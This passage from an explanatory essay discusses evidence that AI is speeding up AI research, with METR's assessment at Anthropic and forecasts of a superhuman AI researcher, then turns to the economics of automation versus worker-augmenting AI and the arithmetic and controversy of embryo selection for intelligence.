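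These statements can all be true. AI could be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, if the remaining problems get harder as AI does more of the research. Something may also have changed in the six weeks between the report and the interview. But the report is probably the better evidence about speed, because its October finding is part of a formal assessment of the risks of AI research and development, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave his judgement in an interview.

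### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, got a much closer look at a rival company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence on the loop so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

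The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That result depends on the method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

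A faster pace could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

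Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a public document in August the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

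The share of code that AI writes is a poorer guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at more than 80 per cent by May 2026. But Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view of the company's figures, considered the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on things other than code, and every result needs both, even instant coding can at most double their output. Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out a task someone else has specified, working out how to reach a goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. A system that designed its own successor would need to do all three.

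### From a speed-up to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, used METR's figures to forecast dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This is roughly 1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on things other than their labour, such as computing power.

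They then forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" using methods that each extend a different trend. This arrival is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up AI.

| Basis of the forecast | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try), continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
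| Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain the loop | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated histories that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

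All the forecasters concluded that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at almost every task before 2028.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from the same company. The full model had also given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. The forecasters took the surprising reading to mean that the model was too cautious, but the reading could instead have been too high. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3.

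Their forecasts have changed over time, but in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) left the dates almost unchanged. They worked mainly from how many times faster AI made programmers, subtracting 1 from that multiple and estimating how long the result took to double. In an earlier review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The forecasters were therefore somewhat too bold about 2025 and, if METR is right, too cautious about late 2026.

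Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and devotes a section to the many sceptics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Returns that diminish

Whether a doubling of the pace at one company becomes an explosion depends on *k*. Yudkowsky describes what would happen at several values of *k*.

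In Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in performance takes many times more computing than the last. Suppose the gain from *w* units of mental work is the base-ten logarithm of *w*. A million units then produce a gain of 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to its work, the gain rises only to about 6.000003, and further rounds add practically nothing. Amplifying humans through gene editing, drugs and brain interfaces also disappoints in this scenario, because extra intelligence is either impossible to produce or not worth producing. Sharply diminishing returns are therefore a reason to expect less from both routes, not to prefer IA.

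In the middle case, which he calls "intelligence combustion", *k* is just above 1. The world economy has behaved this way for decades, as people have reinvested their discoveries and grown steadily richer. Machines would still overtake people, but less suddenly, because AI would raise the growth rate gradually as it took over more of the world's mental work. No single system would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time might eventually fall to between a month and a year.

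Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he infers that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also supports the case for amplified humans at least as much, because it is evidence about brains and would suggest that biological enhancement could still improve them.

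The evidence from 2026 bears on this only for the near future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. Lorica says this finding covers the next year. Most of the data came from tasks with clear answers, at a single company. If deciding what to work on proves much harder to automate than doing the work, the loop of AI speeding up AI research could slow down once the easier part has been automated.

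### Teams without a ceiling, and routes that merge

Another objection is that machines would have to overtake groups of people, not just a single brain. Science is the work of millions of people, and there is no obvious limit to what a group can do if its tools keep improving. Bostrom himself lists many ways to make groups more intelligent: better norms of argument, scientific journals, peer review, patents, and bringing more of the world's people into productive work. He wanted people to pursue all of them vigorously.

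The objection refutes the claim that human progress must soon stop, but it does much less to show that groups of people will stay ahead of machines. Machines can form groups too, and could adopt any better way of organising research that people discover. They could also exchange results far faster than people can talk, and add members without waiting for them to grow up. A human team can always use the machines as tools, so in principle it need never do worse than the machines alone, but its success is no longer amplification if the people add nothing to the result.

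Bostrom expected a machine superintelligence to develop human enhancement quickly, along with many other technologies that are possible in theory. Building the machines first might therefore be the best way to get much more intelligent people, provided that the machines turn out to be safe. But these amplified humans would enter an economy that already had machines able to do their work. They would be economically important only if they could do something that the machines could not, or if people preferred a human to do it.

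Whole brain emulation would further blur the distinction between amplified humans and machines. In Bostrom's description, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, scan them and run a model of all its connections on a computer. A faithful copy might keep the person's memories and personality while gaining the speed and ability to be copied that he attributes to machines. But he thought a cruder, distorted version would probably come first, and that even before then the research would probably help engineers build brain-like AI that didn't copy any particular person.

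## The case for building AI that makes workers more valuable

Economists mostly debate whether companies will design AI to extend what workers can do or to replace them, a more immediate question than which route will reach superintelligence first. Some argue that companies put too much effort into replacing people and that governments should change this. Others doubt that anyone can tell in advance which effect a technology will have. Both camps usually use the task model, which shows how an invention can raise output and still lower wages.

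### How the task model works

The task model breaks production into tasks. To produce a car, a firm must design it, buy the parts and weld them together, and it gives each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. A welding robot can fully replace a welder at welding, but extra welding can't make up for missing parts.

Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, describes two opposite effects of giving a worker's task to a machine. The displacement effect is that workers lose the task, which reduces demand for their labour. The productivity effect is that the task becomes cheaper, so the economy can produce more, which raises demand for the work that people still do.

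Suppose that an economy has 100 equally important tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, output is

*Y* = (*y*₁ × *y*₂ × … × *y*₁₀₀)^(1/100),

where each *y* is the amount of one task that gets done. Each task then always earns 1 per cent of total income, so workers receive 60 per cent. If machines take over ten more tasks, workers' share falls to 50 per cent. Half of the new output is worth more than 60 per cent of the old only if output has risen by more than 20 per cent, so with the same number of workers, anything less lowers wages.

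A 20 per cent rise in output is hard to achieve. The displaced workers move to the 50 tasks that people still do, which raises output by about 9.5 per cent. If the new machines only match what people used to produce in the other ten tasks, output rises no further and wages fall by about 9 per cent. Wages rise only if the machines do at least 2.5 times as much of each task as people did. If they do ten times as much, output rises by 38 per cent and wages by 15 per cent. *Automation and New Tasks* therefore concludes that the threat to wages comes from "so-so technologies", which displace people but save little money, rather than from highly productive ones.

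Now suppose a tool doubles people's productivity in all 60 of their tasks. Output is multiplied by 2^0.6, an increase of about 52 per cent. Workers still receive 60 per cent of it, so wages also rise by about 52 per cent.

This comparison gives the tool an advantage, because it improves 60 tasks while the machines take over only ten. A tool that doubled productivity in ten tasks would raise both output and wages by about 7 per cent. If machines took over those ten tasks and did twice as much of each, output would rise by about 17 per cent, but wages would fall by 2 per cent.

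If the elasticity were below 0.4 in this economy, even a small improvement in workers' tools would lower wages, because the tasks done by machines would become the bottleneck and the machines' owners would collect the gains.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, find that automating more tasks always reduces labour's share of national income and can reduce wages. Restrepo's later review finds that the share falls at the firms that automate, but that the effect on the whole economy is harder to determine. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, creating new tasks for people is the strongest force counteracting these effects. If the example economy gained ten such tasks, people would do 70 out of 110 and labour's share would rise to about 64 per cent.

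### What would make AI "pro-worker"

Three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology make the fullest case for steering AI. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Expertise earns a high wage only if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in the United States controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

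They imagine three AI tools that all help get vehicles repaired but affect the value of aircraft mechanics' expertise differently. The first uses cameras and sensors to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for trained mechanics and the mechanics' expertise becomes nearly worthless. The second suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then handle rarer and harder faults. The third helps mechanics retrain to maintain spacecraft, which gives them new expertise to sell in a growing field with almost no existing workers to compete against.

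Acemoglu and colleagues extend a classification from Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, to five types of technology:

| Type | Example | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | About the same | Ambiguous |
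| Automation | A robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen meter lets a technician do what once took a laboratory | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that specialists must plan and install | Rises | Yes |

The cable stripper is classed as "ambiguous" only because it can affect prices. In the 100-task example, every worker became more productive at once, but a tool for a single trade can lower the price of that trade's work. If electricians wire buildings twice as fast and the price of wiring falls by more than half, they earn less per hour. Much of intelligence amplification by external tools would fall into this category, since a tool can make a person better at a job without making that person's labour more valuable.

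Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI is better suited to collaborating with people than to automating their work. A system that replaces an expert has to be right nearly all the time, but a tool that assists one can be useful even if it sometimes misleads them, as a stethoscope does. They doubt that machines able to outperform people at most work are close, and think it foolish to plan as if such machines were certain to arrive.

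This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. In November 2026, nine months after that paper, the AI Futures Project forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If that is right, a firm has good reason to hesitate before spending five years developing tools for its experts.

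### Why companies might automate too much

Tools that make workers more productive should also make money, so the case for government action needs a reason why firms would not build enough of them. Acemoglu and colleagues point to "rents", the part of a wage above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm's best-selling product depends on staff who are hard to replace and can therefore demand high pay. A machine that can do their work could raise profits even if it is slightly less productive, because the owners would no longer have to share the profits with those staff. Firms in conflict with a trade union have a similar motive to automate.

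Developers may have distorted incentives too. The largest AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups build products that those companies might buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology among computer scientists that the field's highest goal is to build machines that outperform humans at everything. They admit that there is no authoritative estimate of how much is invested in each kind of AI, so their claim that the market undersupplies pro-worker tools rests largely on anecdotes.

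The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument about power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He starts with Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and argues that the wish to imitate people has drawn researchers towards machines that replace human workers. Indispensable workers can bargain for higher pay and political influence. If machines can replace them, they depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the technology. A government could still share the wealth, but the recipients would have little power to stop a later government from taking it back. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power cannot improve their position.

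Brynjolfsson also thinks that AI that imitates people creates less wealth than AI that extends what they can do. He imagines that engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine or aircraft. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and about 60 per cent of workers now have occupations that did not exist in 1940.

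This thought experiment shows the limits of automating a fixed list of jobs. It applies less to machines that can do research, because a machine that replaced Greek inventors as well as potters could have developed the new goods. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power would be even stronger for such machines, because inventors would be replaceable too.

Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, managers and politicians all favour automation too much. Researchers find it convenient to copy a human skill because people have already proved that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace one worker at a time than to redesign a business. American tax law encourages them to automate by taxing wages more heavily than capital gains. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson wants to remove the excess incentive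 to automate, not to slow the technology down. One of his remedies is to replace Turing's test with benchmarks for what people and machines can do together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar proposal, so that developers have a reason to compete on how much their systems help people.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for American policy:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports staff. Government insurance programmes pay 43 per cent of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill.
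2. Bring AI experts into government.
3. Fund research into how people and AI can work well together.
4. Award some of this money through competitions for the best results.
5. Make taxes on hiring and training workers equal to those on equipment and software.
6. Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies.
7. Give workers a say in how companies develop and use AI.
8. Protect workers and creators whose expertise companies use to train AI.
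9. Loosen licensing rules, so that nurses with better tools can do some of a doctor's work.

### Can anyone tell which technologies are pro-worker?

The economist Joshua Gans says he does not know what pro-worker AI is, and doubts that anyone does after reading the proposal. He points out that expertise is valuable because it is scarce, but a tool that expands many workers' capabilities makes it less scarce, so the two parts of the definition are in tension.

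His best example is education. Schools are an expertise-levelling technology because they enable more people to do what only a few could do before. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Hardly anyone would say that this makes schools bad for workers, or even that their effect is ambiguous.

Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that "ambiguous" only means that some workers lose, which is also true of schooling. But this reply weakens the case for the category they favour, new tasks, because a new task benefits workers without hurting others only while it is new. They concede that people who learn to maintain spacecraft today will be tomorrow's established workers, and may then resent a tool that trains newcomers faster.

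Their real examples are also hard to classify. They consider an AI assistant that prompts cleaners through their tasks and checks the results to be potentially pro-worker, but not the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little and that the main difference is what the employer intends. An official who subsidised the cleaners' assistant might find that employers used it the way Amazon uses its app.

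Gans also criticises the policies, which he calls unobjectionable but not clearly connected to any market failure. This is too harsh on tax reform, since a tax system that favours machines over workers gives firms a direct reason to automate too much. The criticism is fairer when applied to the licensing proposal, which would help nurses partly at the expense of doctors, so whether the proposal is "pro-worker" depends on which workers one has in mind.

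### One person's automation is another's augmentation

Gans had already developed a more formal objection. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that a machine that replaces a rare skill can augment everyone who lacks it. They adapt one of Acemoglu's models, in which a product needs equal amounts of two tasks. Only specialists can do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Without AI, firms hire only specialists, who do both tasks, and everyone else must rely on self-employment.

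For example, suppose there are two other workers for every specialist. A specialist earns up to 1 unit, and the others earn 0.70 each in self-employment. An AI then takes over the specialists' task. Splitting the work between person and machine wastes 30 per cent of output, and the AI costs 40 per cent of what remains. Each worker can spend all their time on the easy task and earn 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84 units. The specialist can lose up to 16 per cent, but the other two each gain 20 per cent, and total earnings rise. If everyone had been a specialist, the same AI could have made them all worse off, as Brynjolfsson fears.

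London taxi drivers, for example, typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and then digital maps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but many more people could drive passengers for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, while more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber by 2023.

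Acemoglu and colleagues accept that new drivers far outnumber the old ones, but they decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it devalued the old drivers' expertise. The two groups of economists agree on most of the facts here but disagree about whether to judge a technology by the value of expertise or by the opportunities of workers as a whole.

Agrawal and colleagues add that technologies designed to augment people can increase inequality. Personal computers grew partly out of Engelbart's work on amplifying human intellect, but they raised productivity most among highly educated people and displaced many clerks and bookkeepers. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), the same three economists conclude that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites".

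They claim only that their argument is plausible, and note that an AI's owners could keep the gains if they had enough market power. The argument also depends on automation stopping partway. Maps helped new drivers because somebody still had to drive. Driverless taxis take over the driving too, which leaves no work for the drivers whom maps had helped.

### Autonomous and non-autonomous AI in one model

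Ide and Talamàs, two economists at IESE Business School in Spain, model the distinction between amplification and autonomous AI most directly. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), compares AI that can do projects alone with AI that can only advise.

Every person in the model has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. Each project involves one problem of unknown difficulty. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt projects, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when workers get stuck. Each request takes up a fraction *h* of a solver's time. Since a worker gets stuck on a share 1 − *z* of projects, one solver can support

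*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If *h* is ½, this means two workers who can solve nothing themselves, or four who can solve half of their problems.

Autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver, while non-autonomous AI can only be a solver. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. They call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was a solver.

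Their illustrations set *h* at ½, spread knowledge evenly across the population and give the AI a knowledge of either 0.425 or 0.85. Solving the model with these values gives the following earnings, measured in completed projects:

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI, basic (0.425) | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI, advanced (0.85) | 0.43 | 2.00 |
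| Advice-only AI (0.425) | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice-only AI (0.85) | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable workers because the best problem solvers switch from helping people to supervising machines, which leaves human workers with weaker advisers. Advanced autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable because they can get good advice from the machine. The most knowledgeable gain in both cases, since they can apply their expertise to large numbers of cheap machine workers. People in the middle, who know about as much as the AI, always lose.

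Advice-only AI has nearly the opposite effect. It doesn't compete with the least knowledgeable workers for projects, and its advice is practically free because the computers have no other use. The most knowledgeable workers earn less than they would with autonomous AI, and in this example less than with no AI, because they lose their advantage as advisers and gain no machine workers.

Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, since advice-only AI leaves some computers idle. But in this example the advanced AI raises people's combined earnings by about 26 per cent if it can only advise, and by about 3 per cent if it can work alone. Most of the extra output from autonomous AI goes to the owners of the computers. A government that restricted autonomy would give up output to get higher and more equal wages. It could do as well or better by allowing autonomy and taxing the owners, but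 Brynjolfsson worries that people who had lost their bargaining power could not count on such a tax to last.

These results depend on the assumption that there are more projects than people and machines can carry out, which rules out unemployment. In an extension where machines outnumber the available projects, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. In another, the AI can solve every problem, and even the most knowledgeable people lose out. Ide and Talamàs also treat autonomy as all or nothing, although most real systems fall in between.

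### Human ability as a fixed quantity

All these models take people's abilities as given. Restrepo assigns each group of workers a fixed productivity at each task, Agrawal and colleagues fix the number of specialists, and Ide and Talamàs fix everyone's knowledge. They study what kind of machine to give people as they are now.

Acemoglu and colleagues are a partial exception, because they want AI to help workers acquire expertise faster. A mechanic keeps what she learns from a simulator after she switches it off, so the simulator passes one test for amplifying the person and not just her output. But Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind training for particular jobs, not raising people's general ability to learn or reason.

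The model of Ide and Talamàs suggests why this omission matters. If a person near the top in knowledge could solve one more problem in every hundred, she would earn about 0.085 more per period without AI and 0.035 more with basic autonomous AI. With advanced autonomous AI she would earn 0.13 more, because she could apply the improvement to a much larger team of machines. With advanced advice-only AI, the same improvement would be worth nothing to most of the least knowledgeable 73 per cent, who all follow the same advice and earn the same wage. The value of making people more capable therefore depends on which machines they work with and whether they still know more than those machines. The model cannot show what strong amplification would be worth, because its most knowledgeable people can already solve every problem.

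## How far and how soon human intelligence can be raised

Economic models of automation usually hold human ability fixed, which is a reasonable simplification unless somebody can change that ability by much. Embryo selection is the only genetic method that companies already sell, and it probably adds a few IQ points at best. Methods that might add fifty points or more depend on cell biology that nobody has worked out. Brain implants have so far helped patients regain lost abilities but haven't made anyone more intelligent.

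### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Variance is the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose a polygenic score explains a share *v* of the variance in IQ, counting only the effects of the child's own genes. The part of IQ that the score captures then has a standard deviation of 15√*v* points across the population. Only about half of the genetic variance occurs within families, so the standard deviation among one couple's embryos is about 15√(*v*/2) points.

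The last ingredient is the expected maximum, *E*(*n*). This is how many standard deviations above average the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve will be, on average. Parents who choose the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one can expect

gain = *E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*v*/2).

For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is 1.54. A score that explains 33 per cent of the variance gives a gain of 1.54 × 15 × √0.165, or about 9 points. If the score explains 5 per cent, the gain is under 4 points.

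| Embryos | Gain if *v* is 5% | Gain if *v* is 33% | Gain if *v* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon add little, because each further step into the tail of a bell curve takes many more of them. Better scores also have diminishing returns, since doubling *v* raises the gain by only 41 per cent.

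The right-hand column matches the assumption in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos and simulated ten million couples. The best of ten embryos came out 11.5 points ahead of a random one. If selection remains a single choice among a couple's embryos, they expected its effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic, though large effects could build up over several generations. They thought very large changes would be possible if scientists also learn to make sperm and eggs from stem cells.

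The 33 per cent figure comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen pooled studies of the share of variation in intelligence scores that common DNA variants can explain. He treated the resulting gain of 9 points from choosing among ten embryos as an upper limit, and estimated that the best genetic score available in 2016 would give about 3.

### What is left after IVF

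Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Branwen puts the typical number at about five, and many of those don't survive freezing, fail to implant, or are miscarried. When the top-ranked embryo fails, the parents move on to the second.

Suppose a couple has five embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance in IQ. If the highest-scoring embryo always became a baby, the gain would be 2.8 points. If each embryo instead has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a baby, on average only 1.5 of the five could be born, so the parents are in effect choosing the best of one or two. The average gain among couples who have a baby then falls to about 0.9 points.

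Branwen modelled these losses in more detail, using records from two groups of IVF patients and the 2016 score. The expected gains were 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points. At the time, screening cost about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo, and whether it was worth the money depended on which estimate of the dollar value of an IQ point he used. Scores have improved since, but he doubted that this kind of selection would ever raise a trait by more than half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points.

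### Why scores predict less well between siblings

Researchers usually test polygenic scores on unrelated people, so the scores reflect differences in upbringing as well as genes. For example, parents who pass on variants linked to long schooling may also have more money and books. Two embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of a score's predictive power doesn't help in choosing between them. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, which summarises a report by Turley and colleagues, describes this as a major drawback of the embryo selection services on sale.

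*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* tested this directly in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales. Among unrelated adults, a score one standard deviation higher went with general cognitive ability 0.30 standard deviations higher. Between twins, the figure was only 0.15. The researchers object to calling the half that disappears "bias", since it helps predict how unrelated children will do, but parents can't use it to choose among their own embryos. In the formula, *v* is roughly the square of these figures, so using the twin figure lowers the gain from ten embryos from about 5 points to about 2.5.

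The geneticist Sasha Gusev made the best-known sceptical estimate in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He started from a large study of siblings in which common variants explained 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. He argued that no score of this type could explain more than that, however much data went into it. Selecting among ten embryos with a score that reached this ceiling would gain about 6 IQ points. The score available when he wrote explained 4.9 per cent of the variance and would gain about 3.5 points. For comparison, the same person's result on an IQ test typically changes by 8 points within a month.

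Researchers at a screening company have since reported much better results from their own score. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, its effect within families was 88 per cent as large as its effect among unrelated people. They also argued that earlier work had understated what scores can do because it relied on poor tests. The main test in their British data has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and the results of people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.6. Random error in a test makes the score's effect look smaller than it is. Without correcting for this error, their score explained about 13 per cent of the variance within families, just under Gusev's ceiling. With the correction, it explained about 20 per cent, which implies a gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos.

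The correction is sound in principle, because an embryo's genes affect the child's ability and not the noise in a test. If the correction is right, Gusev's ceiling was probably too low as well. But the company treats its method as a trade secret. All three reviewers of the paper at first asked for the full algorithm, and one recommended rejection without it. The editors published the paper anyway but conceded that outsiders could not verify the headline figure.

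Most of the disagreement about embryo selection therefore comes down to *v*:

| Estimate | Share of variance (*v*) | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, adults | 2% | 2.4 |
| Gusev, score available when he wrote | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| Gusev, ceiling | 14% | 6 |
| Screening company's researchers, corrected | 20% | 7 |
| Branwen, upper limit | 33% | 9 |
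| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 |

All of these figures are for ten healthy embryos, before any losses in IVF.

Selecting embryos for one trait can also change others. Some genetic variants associated with longer schooling are also associated with bipolar disorder, and Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could raise the risk of that illness by a factor of about 1.4. The company's researchers looked for similar harm from their intelligence score and found that children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. But they compared children from different families, so some of the difference may come from the children's homes.

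### What companies sell and what critics answer

Steve Hsu is a physicist who co-founded the company Genomic Prediction. In Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, he says he expects people would be interested in a test that gave a child "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT."

Nucleus Genomics, a start-up funded by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, is now the most prominent seller of embryo testing. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported that the company screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, eye colour and intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes the models Nucleus introduced in September, which use about seven million genetic variants. The company tested the models on some 40,000 British siblings, and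 the intelligence model explained about 19 per cent of the variation in that test.

Nucleus calculates a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The highest-scoring embryo's expected advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points, close to what the formula gives for a *v* of 19 per cent. Gusev had already objected to comparing the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest, because no parent would otherwise pick the lowest on purpose.

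Even 7.2 points is an average, and individual results would vary widely. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a brother or sister conceived without selection would still have the higher IQ about three times in ten. Nobody has checked these predictions on people who were selected as embryos. Branwen dates the first baby born after selection on several polygenic traits to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is six.

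In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. According to Radar Digital, the division found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had gone further in December 2025, stating that polygenic screening lacked the evidence of safety and efficacy needed for clinical use, even against disease. It considers selection for intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine.

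Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, contrasts these services with the genetic tests that doctors have used for decades. A laboratory can reliably detect an extra chromosome, or the mutation that causes sickle cell anaemia, and anyone with that mutation gets the disease. No single variant has a comparable effect on IQ. Others object to the social effect of screening. Fechtel, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses start-ups such as Herasight, another screening company, of pressing parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. That objection would get stronger if the predictions improved.

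### How many parents would use it

Older polls suggest little enthusiasm for testing embryos for intelligence. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on a website about effective altruism, cites three in which between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved. It also cites Shulman and Bostrom's caution that IVF had similarly low approval until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which opinion changed quickly.

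Interest is higher in recent surveys. In a survey published in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could slightly raise their child's chance of getting into a top-100 university. About 38 per cent said they would probably use embryo selection to do it, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare the child for entrance tests.

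People's choices about embryo screening may differ from the views they endorse. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan 2026) reports a study in which 61 per cent of participants were willing to screen for non-medical traits. When asked in general terms, they were more comfortable with screening against disease. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

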